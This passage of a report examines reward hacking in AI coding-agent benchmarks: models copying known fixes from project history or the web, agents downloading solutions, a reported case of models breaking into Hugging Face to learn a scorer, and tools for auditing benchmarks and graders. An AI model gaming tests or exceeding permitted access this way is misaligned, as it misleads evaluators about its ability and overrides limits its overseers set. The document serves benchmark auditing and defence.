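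IQuestLab later announced that its open model IQuest-Coder-V1 had scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and it published the transcripts. Readers noticed that the model had used the same loophole, looking up later fixes in the history. According to AICybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used containers that predated the repair. It reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, a loss of 26 tasks.

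Terminal-Bench's two definitions don't quite cover this case, because the model did the reward hacking but its developer, IQuestLab, had supplied the faulty environment, apparently by accident. One commenter on Hacker News assumed an honest oversight, and another replied that reading a single transcript would have revealed the problem. Both could be right. IQuestLab deserves credit for publishing the evidence against its own score, since a developer that announced only a percentage would probably have kept its score.

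SWE-bench's repair did not fix benchmarks that had built their containers separately. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found the same leak in SWE-bench Pro and estimated that it raised pass rates by up to 6.9%. They also tried to reproduce 66 of developers' published scores across four benchmarks. Only five were higher than their own results could explain, and four of those were on SWE-bench Pro. This is consistent with the leak, though differences between scaffolds could also be responsible. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists reports of the same problem on Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

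### Copied answers and lost points

Newer models look up answers far more often than the ones CAISI tested. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without telling the auditor which attempts had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's history.

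Cursor then removed the history and blocked the web, apart from sites needed to install software. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Together, the two results suggest that the model often copied answers it didn't need. It had passed about 637 tasks, of which about 401 involved a retrieved fix. With those sources closed, it passed about 103 fewer. Even if all 103 were tasks where it had copied the fix, it could still solve roughly three quarters of the 401 without looking up the answer. It may have remembered some of those fixes from training. Some of the 103 may also have failed because the agent could no longer read ordinary documentation. So it would be wrong either to discard the 63% of passes that involved a retrieved fix or to accept the original score.

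Cursor's results also show that reward hacking can change a ranking. A loophole, unlike an unfair test, affects only the agents that use it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting, with scores before and after Cursor closed the loopholes. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 drops from ninth to last. Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rises from fifteenth to eighth because it loses only 0.3 points. The correlation between the rankings before and after is about 0.76, compared with 0.958 for the Terminal-Bench 2.1 repairs.

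Cursor has an incentive to criticize public benchmarks because it promotes a private one of its own. But the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro was for its own model, Composer 2.5, which fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor's containers, like IQuestLab's, were out of date, so the part of the gap that came from project history may be smaller with current ones. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt, as Jain reports that agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

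NIST describes an earlier study by Scale AI in which models searched for the answers to benchmark questions. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could pass. Maintainers should treat any site that holds a benchmark's answers or grading software as a target.

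Blocking internet access only partly solves the problem. In its SWE-bench runs, Epoch AI blocks the network and also deletes all history after the original bug report. *Coding or Cheating?* cites findings that agents still look for answers without a network, and that prompts naming the forbidden sources reduce this behaviour. Some benchmarks also need internet access because using it well is part of the task.

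### The cases on Terminal-Bench

The widest of these reviews covered nine benchmarks using Meerkat, a system for searching large collections of transcripts. The review found cheating in at least 28 submissions, including the top three on Terminal-Bench 2. This figure counts submissions, so it can't be compared with CAISI's percentages, which are based on single attempts. The cheating among the top entries is worrying because those are the most likely to attract customers.

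Terminal-Bench's announcement names three agents and gives some of their developers' explanations. The first, OB-1 from OpenBlock Labs, appeared to have taken first place on version 1.0 in September 2025, but OpenBlock had set a 30-minute limit for every task when most allowed five minutes. This gave the agent more time on 75 of the 80 tasks and less on three. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) says the team believed OpenBlock had acted in good faith. OpenBlock said it hadn't known that changing the limits was forbidden. It quickly resubmitted with the correct limits, and OB-1 returned to first place.

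The second, more serious finding about OB-1 was that OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions to the tasks inside the agent's program. Terminal-Bench removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. It is unlikely that anyone encrypted the solutions by accident, but the announcement doesn't say who did it or why.

QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's tests as part of its setup. QuantFlow said the upload code was left over from its own automated testing and that it had included the code in the official submission by mistake. That is plausible, because developers need the tests when they check an agent privately. The agent had an improper advantage either way, so Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to submit again.

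The third agent, ForgeCode, begins each task by writing a file of notes. In several trials it downloaded the solution and put it in the notes. Terminal-Bench lists this among its instances of cheating but applied the lighter penalty for reward hacking, scoring those trials as zero and leaving the other scores unchanged. That penalty seems fair if the agent found the solutions on its own, but if ForgeCode's developers designed the note-writing step to search for them, that would be cheating. The announcement doesn't establish which happened and includes no statement from the developers.

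### The new rules

Submitters to the version 2.0 leaderboard now have to provide a transcript, in a standard format, for every passing trial. A judging model checks each transcript for reward hacking. If it finds any, the trial scores zero, but the submitter can challenge the finding. Terminal-Bench also promised to publish the judging model's code so developers could check their own entries before submitting.

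Cheating by the submitter leads to immediate removal, and the Terminal-Bench team decides case by case whether the organisation may return. Automatic checks look for forbidden settings, such as altered time limits. The team relies on other people to notice and report anything subtler after the results are public.

Reading only the passing trials saves money and still protects the score, since a failed attempt to cheat doesn't raise it. But reviewers then miss the early warning that failed attempts provide, because a strategy that fails against the current grader may work after the grader is changed. CAISI's records contained many more failed attempts than successful ones.

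### How far to trust a judging model

CAISI's experience suggests that models need a lot of help to review transcripts for cheating. Its reviewer models had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had solved the task until CAISI told them. They also mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, particularly on hacking challenges, where the intended solution can look strange. Giving them the official solution and rewriting vague task rules each made them much more reliable. CAISI deliberately started with reviewers that flagged too much, so that people could discard the false alarms.

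False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. The agent with 356 passing trials, for example, had four reward hacks among them. If a judging model caught three of the four and wrongly flagged 2% of the other passes, about seven of its ten flags would be wrong. Without a successful challenge, the agent would lose about 1.6 points it had earned, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring entries on the leaderboard. If 63% of the passes were hacks, as Cursor found on SWE-bench Pro, the same judging model would flag about 168 hacks and only three legitimate ones.

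Neither Terminal-Bench's announcement nor Jain's article gives an error rate for the judging model. Poolside, another developer of coding models, also built a judging model. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that this model and manual review together found no significant reward hacking in Poolside's results. Poolside had also removed the leaked history from the tasks and offered its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. Sharing those fixes is more useful to everyone else than Poolside's finding about its own models.

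Maintainers can measure these errors by creating cases where the answer is known. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) changes the tasks of Terminal-Bench so that software can detect when an agent opens hidden solutions or tests. Every flag corresponds to a real access, so nobody has to interpret what the agent was doing. The method finds only the kinds of hack its designers prepared for, so the hacking rates it reports are minimums. But maintainers could run a judging model on the same transcripts and count how many of the known hacks it misses.

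Submitters also supply their own transcripts and could edit them. A transcript of an agent with stored answers might show nothing except a suspiciously quick success. To detect stored answers, someone has to inspect the agent or run it again. In 2025 Terminal-Bench said it intended to add an optional check for developers who supplied everything needed to reproduce their results. Requiring that check for the top few entries, which are the ones people quote, would cost much less than rerunning the whole leaderboard.

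### Who can overrule the maintainers

Under Terminal-Bench's rules, a submitter who challenges a finding cannot appeal to anyone outside the team. The team writes the rules, runs the judging model and decides who may submit again. It also depends on grants from companies whose models compete on the leaderboard. The published cases don't suggest bias. The team accepted an innocent explanation from OpenBlock the first time, and it let QuantFlow try again. Still, being named as a cheat can ruin a small company, and the team's good judgement in three cases is little protection against a mistaken or biased finding in a later one.

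Honeycomb's match rate looked like strong evidence of cheating until SWE-bench's maintainers opened the file and counted the patches. A careless maintainer could easily misjudge such a case. A fair procedure would give the submitter the evidence and some time to reply before any public accusation. If leaving the score up would mislead people in the meantime, the maintainers could mark it as disputed before the submitter replies. Two or three reviewers from other benchmark teams could make the final decision on contested removals without much work.

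Publishing the judging model's code lets honest submitters find problems before they are accused of cheating, but it also lets dishonest ones keep adjusting an agent until the model stops flagging it. Terminal-Bench could reduce this risk by having people read a random sample of the transcripts the model cleared, which would also let it estimate how much cheating the model misses.

### What commercial secrecy costs

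Transcripts can reveal a company's prompts, its tools and the order in which its agent uses them. For a company that sells a scaffold, these may be most of the product. This affects much of the field because most entries on SWE-bench's Lite and Verified leaderboards come from industry, according to Martinez and Franch (2026), who studied 212 entries. A strict rule requiring transcripts could drive some of the best agents off a leaderboard and leave buyers with only the companies' own claims about them.

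CAISI suggests that evaluators who can't publish everything could release transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, or at least describe their settings and how they looked for cheating. A subset is enough to reveal frequent cheating, like that in IQuest-Coder's transcripts, but is much less useful for finding rare cases, such as the five in o4-mini's 498 attempts.

Another compromise would be to publish the agent's actions but redact the company's prompts. This would preserve most of the evidence of reward hacking, because readers could still see the agent's lookups. But it would hide the places where submitters cheat. Pilot received the tests during its setup, and OB-1 carried its answers inside its program. A reader who saw only the actions might have missed both.

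Companies with trade secrets to protect could instead show the full transcripts and the agent to the maintainers in confidence. Outsiders would have to trust the maintainers, as they already do for benchmarks with private answers, but the maintainers could rerun and inspect the agent. A company that refuses even this can still publish its own score, but it shouldn't be listed on a leaderboard next to competitors who let others check their work.

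## Automated audits of many benchmarks

The audits of SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and HAL each covered one or two benchmarks. Since 2025, researchers have also audited benchmarks in bulk, at first by working through a checklist by hand and then mostly with AI models. The AI tools have found many real faults at low cost, but they also report faults that don't matter or don't exist. They often run on the same models that the benchmarks rank.

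### A checklist applied by hand

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 agent benchmarks and used what they learned to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Most of its 43 items check task validity or outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task should measure. Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader shows that the agent solved the task. The remaining items cover reporting, such as whether the designers disclose known weaknesses.

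WebArena, which tests agents on websites, failed on outcome validity. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the checklist, describes a task that asked how long a journey would take. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but WebArena accepted an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes". WebArena uses a language model to grade some answers, and Zhu and colleagues found no evidence that WebArena's designers had measured that model's accuracy.

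TAU-bench's airline tasks fail on task validity. In 38% of them, the customer asks for something the airline doesn't allow, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. An agent that does nothing therefore outscores one based on GPT-4o, which achieved 35%.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The estimated errors in scores range from about one percentage point to 100, but these figures measure different things:

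| Benchmark | Estimated error | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high | Loose matching and an unreliable judging model |
| KernelBench | 31 points too high | Incorrect programs that had passed its tests |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | 28 points too low | One leading open agent, after websites changed |
| TAU-bench (airline) | 38 points too high | The score of an agent that does nothing |
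| SWE-Lancer | 100 points too high | The score possible without solving any task |

The last two rows show what an agent could score without the intended ability. They don't show that any real agent's score was wrong by that much. The OSWorld figure also looks like an upper limit. Website changes had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks (28%), so the agent lost 28 points only if it would otherwise have solved all 13.

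The checklist has also led to repairs. Zhu and colleagues used it on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that Zhu had helped create. For one type of attack, the grader looked for signs of an attempt without checking that it had worked, which raised scores by 32.5 points. Fixing a second fault, in how the benchmark isolated one of its servers, lowered success rates by another 10%.

A person who uses the checklist has to read a benchmark's code, understand its subject and run experiments to confirm each suspected fault. That is feasible for ten benchmarks but not for the hundreds that researchers publish.

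### BenchGuard: comparing the parts of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that looks for contradictions between the parts of a task. It gives a language model the instructions, the reference solution, the grader and a description of the environment in one prompt. The model works out what the task requires, checks each part against the others, and reports any faults with the lines of code that support them. It also merges findings that a single repair would resolve. BenchGuard doesn't need an agent to attempt the task, so designers can use it before release.

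BenchGuard sorts faults into four categories with 14 subcategories:

- Ground-truth faults are errors in the reference solution, such as a wrong formula or the wrong data.
- Evaluation faults are errors in the grader, such as rejecting a valid output format or allowing too little rounding error.
- Instruction faults include missing, contradictory or impossible requirements.
- Environment faults include missing software, wrong file paths and insufficient resources.

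When a fault could lie in either the instructions or the reference solution, BenchGuard attributes it to the instructions. Tu and colleagues argue that task writers become so used to their own solution that they forget to state the choices behind it.

BenchGuard's first audit covered ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to validate. It found 12 faults that the benchmark's designers confirmed. In one task, the instructions specified a file of heart recordings sampled 1,000 times a second, while the reference solution used a different file sampled 100 times a second. Another task required chemical structures in a standard notation, but its grader checked for drug names. Spotting these faults doesn't take much scientific knowledge, but a reviewer has to read two files side by side.

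The 12 confirmed faults can't show how many BenchGuard misses, because the audit found them. To measure this, Tu and colleagues used 50 tasks from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Human experts had revised 17 of these tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 separate issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of the 24 (54.2%). Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together identified 20 (83.3%) and came close on three more.

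This test is not fully independent, because the company Phylo published the expert revisions and four of BenchGuard's six authors list Phylo as an affiliation. A language model decided whether each finding matched an expert's issue. When Tu and colleagues repeated the matching with two other models, they got 19 and 17 exact matches instead of 20. They also checked all 20 original exact matches by hand and found no mistakes.

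The five-model audit of the 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. The models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, and 272 did not even partly match any issue the experts had found. Tu and colleagues then had to sort through these themselves, which took under an hour. They dismissed 248 as too minor, too general or a matter of legitimate scientific choice. The other 24 pointed to five possible faults that the experts had missed. For example, all five models flagged a reference solution that left out two biological samples, although the task did not tell the agent to do so.

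### Auto Benchmark Audit: 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea on a much larger scale. One agent downloads a benchmark and puts its files into a common format. A second agent inspects each task with ordinary software tools and looks for problems in the instructions, environment and grading. In the main study, the auditing agent was Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code.

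The auditor estimates whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the instructions, could produce a solution that the grader would accept. A fault is minor if they could do so only with extra research or some luck, and major if expertise couldn't make up for the missing or contradictory information. A task that is clear but very hard has no fault under this rule.

The audit found a major fault in 8,819 of 34,285 tasks (25.7%), so "over a quarter" refers to tasks, not benchmarks. Another 15.1% had only minor faults. The rate of major faults was 14.1% for coding, 20.6% for agents and tool use, and more than 40% for both medicine and safety.

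The 25.7% also applies only to the audited tasks, not to all the tasks in these benchmarks. For large benchmarks the team usually audited a sample of 100 to 500 tasks, so a benchmark with a million questions could carry no more weight than one with 200. In a few benchmarks the auditor found major faults in nearly every task it checked, including 197 of 200 from BenchmarkCards and 115 of 116 from PrefCleanBench. Each of these benchmarks may have a single fault that affects all its tasks, or the auditor's rules may not suit that kind of material.

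To measure false alarms, people checked 56 major findings from 12 widely used benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Because the sample was small, the fully confirmed share in a larger check could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 85%. If the 73% rate held for all major findings and each flagged task had only one, about 19% of the tasks would have a confirmed major fault. This is a rough estimate because many tasks had several findings and the auditor missed some faults.

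Terminal-Bench is a good test of what the auditor misses, because its maintainers had separately proposed repairs to 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues identified 21 faults behind those repairs, and their tool found 17 of them at least partly, including 14 exactly. It also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not proposed to repair. Human reviewers checked seven of these tasks and fully confirmed 73% of the tool's findings on them, so some apparent false alarms were faults the maintainers had overlooked.

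When the same tool could read transcripts of agents attempting the tasks, the share of tasks it rated as having major faults rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points across eight benchmarks. Without transcripts, it had given a major rating to only about half of the tasks that it rated major with them. Transcripts can reveal problems that aren't obvious from a task's files, such as a missing program or a website that has changed. They also seemed to make the findings more accurate, since people fully confirmed 23 of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified.

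On SWE-bench Pro, the version without transcripts found major faults in 85 of 731 tasks and minor faults in another 142, for a total of 227. OpenAI's earlier agent-assisted review called 200 tasks broken, and its human review called 249 broken. The audits may therefore disagree more about how serious the problems are than about which tasks have them. But on SWE-bench Verified, the tool flagged only 57 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI had found flaws in about 82 of the 138 it examined. If OpenAI was right, the tool missed at least 25 flawed tasks.

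Wang and colleagues also report that removing the flagged tasks raises average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing those tasks would probably raise scores less, because an agent that fails a faulty task may also fail the repaired one. When Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired 28 tasks, the average score rose by about 4.2 points.

### BenchJack: how secure the graders are

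BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit mostly look for honest mistakes, whereas BenchJack looks for ways to pass without doing the task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent examine the grading software of ten agent benchmarks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in eight classes, including poor separation between the grader and the agent being tested, answers that agents can reach, and unnecessary permissions. It then built working exploits for all ten benchmarks, which achieved nearly perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks.

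A grader can be exploitable even if no past score came from exploiting it. BenchJack's exploits came from an agent instructed to look for them. Only a review of an ordinary agent's own runs can show whether it cheated. BenchJack could pass almost every task in SWE-bench Verified with its exploits, but when CAISI reviewed transcripts from that benchmark, the model with the most improper passes, o4-mini, had only five in 498 tasks.

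The team also had a second agent repair the flaws, then ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but on most benchmarks BenchJack soon found new ones. After up to three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen below 10% on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, although this shows only that BenchJack found no more working exploits.

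SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained exploitable because the agent and the grader shared an environment, and small changes to the code can't fix that. BenchJack tested an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run its graders in separate containers, which is the kind of redesign needed to fix this problem.

### Does a high score require the ability?

A benchmark can have clear tasks and a secure grader and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a benchmark tests scientific reasoning with questions taken from published papers and lets agents search the web. An agent that finds the right paper can copy the answer without breaking any rule.

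Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call the missing property protocol validity. A benchmark's protocol includes everything the agent can see and change during a test, the feedback it gets, and how the benchmark scores its work. The protocol is valid if an agent needs the intended ability to score well.

Their tool, HackDetect, examines completed runs for a chain of three events: the test exposes a shortcut, such as a public solution; the agent uses it; and the resulting score overstates the agent's ability. A language model judges each suspicious event, and software checks that the evidence the model cites exists in the records. An exposed answer doesn't invalidate a run in which the agent never used it. A score can also overstate ability without the agent using a shortcut, as when an empty submission received full marks on WildClawBench.

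Where they had a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues measured the effect as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. If an agent scores 0.85 after finding the source paper and 0.40 without it, G is 0.45. The five cases they could measure had gaps from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These were cases with known shortcuts, so they show how serious the problem can be and not how serious it usually is.

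Of 960 attempts at Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of research questions, 494 passed, and HackDetect found misleading scores in 331 (67%) of those. In most of the 331 runs, the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. On most other benchmarks the rate was below 11%. Five groups of runs, including those from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, contained only runs that the team had already picked out as suspicious, so their rates can't be generalized to those benchmarks as a whole.

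People also labelled 53 of the Frontier Science runs. HackDetect caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied the source, and wrongly flagged two others. Its precision was 94% (29 of 31 flags) and its recall 76%.

Five of the test suites in the study are internal, apparently from Tencent, where several authors work. HackDetect flagged only three of the 981 runs on them. These suites may well be better protected than public ones, but outsiders can't inspect them to check.

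### How reliable the tools are

The audits look at different evidence, so a benchmark that passes one of them may fail another.

| Audit | What it examines | Who or what confirms a finding | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Tasks, graders and reporting | People, with experiments | No automated findings to score |
| BenchGuard | Task files, sometimes an agent's program | Experts review every finding | Best single model found 13 of 24 known issues |
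| Auto Benchmark Audit | Task files, sometimes transcripts | People checked samples | 73% of 56 major findings fully confirmed |
| BenchJack | Security of the grading software | A working exploit | Exploits worked on all ten benchmarks |
| HackDetect | Transcripts, submissions and grader records | Software checks the cited evidence | 29 of 31 flags correct in one sample |

BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit have been compared directly, with both using Claude Opus 4.6. On BixBench, Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 known issues and BenchGuard found 13. On ScienceAgentBench, each found 10 of 12. The difference on BixBench is too small to show that either tool is better.

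The accuracy figures may not carry over to other benchmarks. When real faults are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, as in searches for cheating. The same tool will therefore be less useful on a benchmark whose maintainers have already fixed most of its faults.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI tools that check code, results and data, recommends giving an auditor some items built to be free of faults and reading every flag it raises on them. Applied to benchmarks, this would measure false alarms directly. It would also avoid a weakness in BenchGuard's test, where a finding that matched no expert revision could be either a false alarm or a fault the experts had missed.

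Running the grader is another way to check a finding. *Veritas* (2026) has one AI agent read a grader and report suspected faults, and a second agent try to refute them. A suspected fault is then confirmed only if it shows up when the real grader marks specially prepared answers. On τ²-bench, *Veritas* confirmed weaknesses in the grading of 57 of 146 tasks. Auto Benchmark Audit, working only from task files, had found no major faults in that benchmark's 114 telecom tasks.

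*Veritas* also examined DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from Datacurve. Datacurve had criticised the graders in SWE-bench Pro. In 36 of 106 tasks, DeepSWE's grader gave full marks to the reference solution after *Veritas* had removed one part of it. Some of those parts may have been unnecessary, but in other cases the grader is probably accepting unfinished work. The audit found this kind of fault more often than it found graders rejecting correct answers.

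*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) concentrated on failures, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench did. It reviewed 150 runs that the benchmarks had marked as failed, so it could not detect runs wrongly marked as passed. Its approach to confirmation is stronger because two groups of people labelled a set of runs without seeing the AI judges' verdicts or each other's labels.

Maintainers' reactions are useful evidence because maintainers know the benchmark and have to deal with the consequences of any change. BenchGuard has the best record of having its findings confirmed by maintainers. ScienceAgentBench's designers confirmed all 12 faults found through it and later released a repaired version. Most of the scores published for that version rose by between 0.3 and 2 points, and one fell by 1.9.

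BenchGuard's results on ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild programs from scratch, are less conclusive. The tool reported 114 likely faults in 45 of the 200 tasks it examined. Tu and colleagues call this result preliminary because the maintainers confirmed some of the faults sent to them but had published no verdict on the rest. The Terminal-Bench comparison shows that maintainers had independently decided to repair many of the faults that Auto Benchmark Audit found. This is good evidence that those faults are real, but it doesn't show how maintainers would respond to hundreds of reports from a tool.

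Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve every repair, because even a small change to the instructions can change what a task measures. This limits how much work automation can save. BenchGuard can read 50 tasks in minutes, but someone who understands bioinformatics still has to decide whether an analysis should include two particular samples.

### Models auditing the tests that rank them

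A language model that audits a benchmark influences a test that will rank it or its successors. Wang and colleagues chose some of their 168 benchmarks from the release report for Claude Opus 4.7, then used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit them. HackDetect normally uses GPT-5.5 as its judge, and GPT-5.5 also made half of the Frontier Science attempts. HackDetect flagged 65% of GPT-5.5's passes and 70% of Kimi K2.6's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

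An automated audit could unintentionally favour models from the auditor's own family. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. An auditor based on A misinterprets the instructions for 10 tasks and wrongly reports them as ambiguous. A failed all 10 for the same reason, but B interpreted five of them correctly and passed. If the maintainers remove the 10 tasks, the tie becomes a lead for A, which scores 66.7% (60 of 90) to B's 61.1% (55 of 90).

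BenchGuard's results show that different auditing models report different problems, but not that any auditor favours related models. On the 50 BixBench tasks, the two Claude models reported 30 cases in which a grader made no allowance for random variation, while GPT-5.4 reported six and the two Gemini models none. Only GPT-5.4 reported that a judging model was biased towards one way of solving a task. At least three of the five models agreed exactly on 11 of the 24 known issues. The tasks a maintainer repaired would therefore depend on which company's model they relied on.

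Auditors could measure favouritism by repeating an audit with models from several companies and recalculating the leaderboard each time. If Claude models rise when Claude selects the tasks to remove, and GPT models rise when GPT does, the audit is biasing the ranking. This test would take little extra work for a tool like BenchGuard, which already runs on models from three companies.

Another response is to limit what the model is used for. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) use models only to label evidence, by majority vote. Fixed rules produce the verdict, and the benchmark's own score stays unchanged. Of the 84 passes they examined on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, 19 (22.6%) met all four of their conditions. One condition is that the agent gets a similar result when it repeats the task, so the agent may have earned many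 of the other 65 passes without being able to reproduce them reliably. Fixed rules make a verdict easier to check, but similar models can still make the same mistake in all three votes.

Some audits don't use language models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reruns the scoring software of three benchmarks on prepared inputs. This method can show that a scorer rewards an empty answer, and no company's model influences the result. However, it requires 100 to 200 lines of special code for each benchmark and can't detect whether instructions would confuse a competent reader.

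*TestJack* (2026) gives models a larger role. One agent examines coding attempts that passed and writes new tests to expose errors in them. A second agent decides which of those tests the task's instructions justify. This can reveal loose graders that audits of failed attempts miss. But a new test can be as unfair as the old ones, and if both agents misread the instructions in the same way, they will add a fault to the benchmark.

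The problem is least serious when anyone can check the finding, for example that the instructions name one file and the reference solution reads another. It then hardly matters which model noticed. The problem is most serious when the correct answer depends on expert judgement. The only BixBench issue that all five models missed entirely was an ambiguous use of the term "frequency ratio", and most of the issues they only partly identified involved conventions of the field. As benchmarks move to harder scientific and professional work, more of their faults are likely to require expert judgement, and maintainers will need experts who can find them without a model's help.

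## Proposed rules for publishing and relying on scores

Liu could audit HAL because the HAL team had chosen to publish its logs. OpenAI chose not to publish its labels for individual SWE-bench tasks, and nobody could force it to publish them. Researchers, campaigners and public bodies have proposed rules that would leave fewer of these choices to the people who run the tests. Leaderboard teams could adopt some of these rules themselves, but others would require government action.

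### What benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted to know which to cite, but after an afternoon of reading they still weren't sure. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the version label on the official one had changed in the meantime.

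A pilot study published in May 2026 examined how much a reader can learn from a benchmark's paper and code repository. It scored twelve well-known papers on five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. A paper's overall score is the average of its scores on the fields that apply to it.

| Field | What a paper should give | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks |
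|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version, set of tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and container | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | A count for each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The older benchmarks, such as MMLU, consist of questions or short programming exercises. Among the agent benchmarks, AgentBench scored highest at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest at 0.20. None of the eight papers reported the cost of running the models.

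None of the eight fully identified its container either. Some gave a tag, a name the owner can later move to a different container, so someone who follows the same instructions next year may run different software. Moghadasi and Ghaderi want designers to instead publish a digest, which is a fingerprint calculated from the container's contents.

In their own figures, removing the harness field lowers the agent benchmarks' average from 0.38 to 0.36, contrary to their suggestion that the field drags it down. The gap between the older benchmarks and the agent benchmarks comes from cost, identity and failures, and cost was scored unevenly. MBPP, one of the older papers, got full marks for reporting training compute. The SWE-bench paper also reported training compute but got zero because it gave no cost for running the models. If MBPP had also got zero, the older benchmarks' average would be 0.59.

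A single rater did all the scoring in one pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second rater could reasonably change two or three scores. Three changes of half a point would move the agent average by only about 0.04, so ordinary disagreements would not close the gap. They scored OSWorld and MLE-bench from the papers' abstracts and code repositories because the web versions failed to load, which is a more serious weakness. The finding that no agent paper gives its running costs is therefore well supported for only six of the eight papers.

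*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, also found poor reporting. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. The records for 96.5% of these results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

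Some of those settings may appear in the original papers but not in the databases that Reuel and colleagues used. Their absence from the databases is still a problem for anyone who wants to compare thousands of scores.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found many omissions but no false statements. They conclude that the best remedy is for the evaluation harness to record the details automatically at the end of each run. They supply a file format for this and about 30 lines of code for each of two existing tools. A leaderboard team could require the file with every entry and show readers which fields are complete, without needing any AI developer's agreement. However, the validation software checks only the file's format, so it would accept an impossible temperature of 999.

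CAISI also wants benchmark designers to document what agents may use, including the internet, and which rules the instructions should contain. Evaluators would then know the intended set-up before running the test, and outsiders who found a loophole could suggest changes.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

A complete record of a run doesn't show whether the tasks were sound. Ganhotra therefore proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*. The trail would accompany the score wherever it appears and document how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the maintainers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains.

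If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, Ganhotra wants a second score on those tasks alone. Suppose an agent solves 400 of 500 tasks, including 20 of the 80 that reviewers consider faulty. Its main score is 80%, and its second score is 90.5% (380 of 420). A reader who sees both can work out that 60 of its 100 failures were on faulty tasks.

The Terminal-Bench team already publishes much of this in its 2.1 audit, which names every faulty task and describes each repair. Liu's proposal to report the share of conversations the grader checked would also fit easily into an audit trail.

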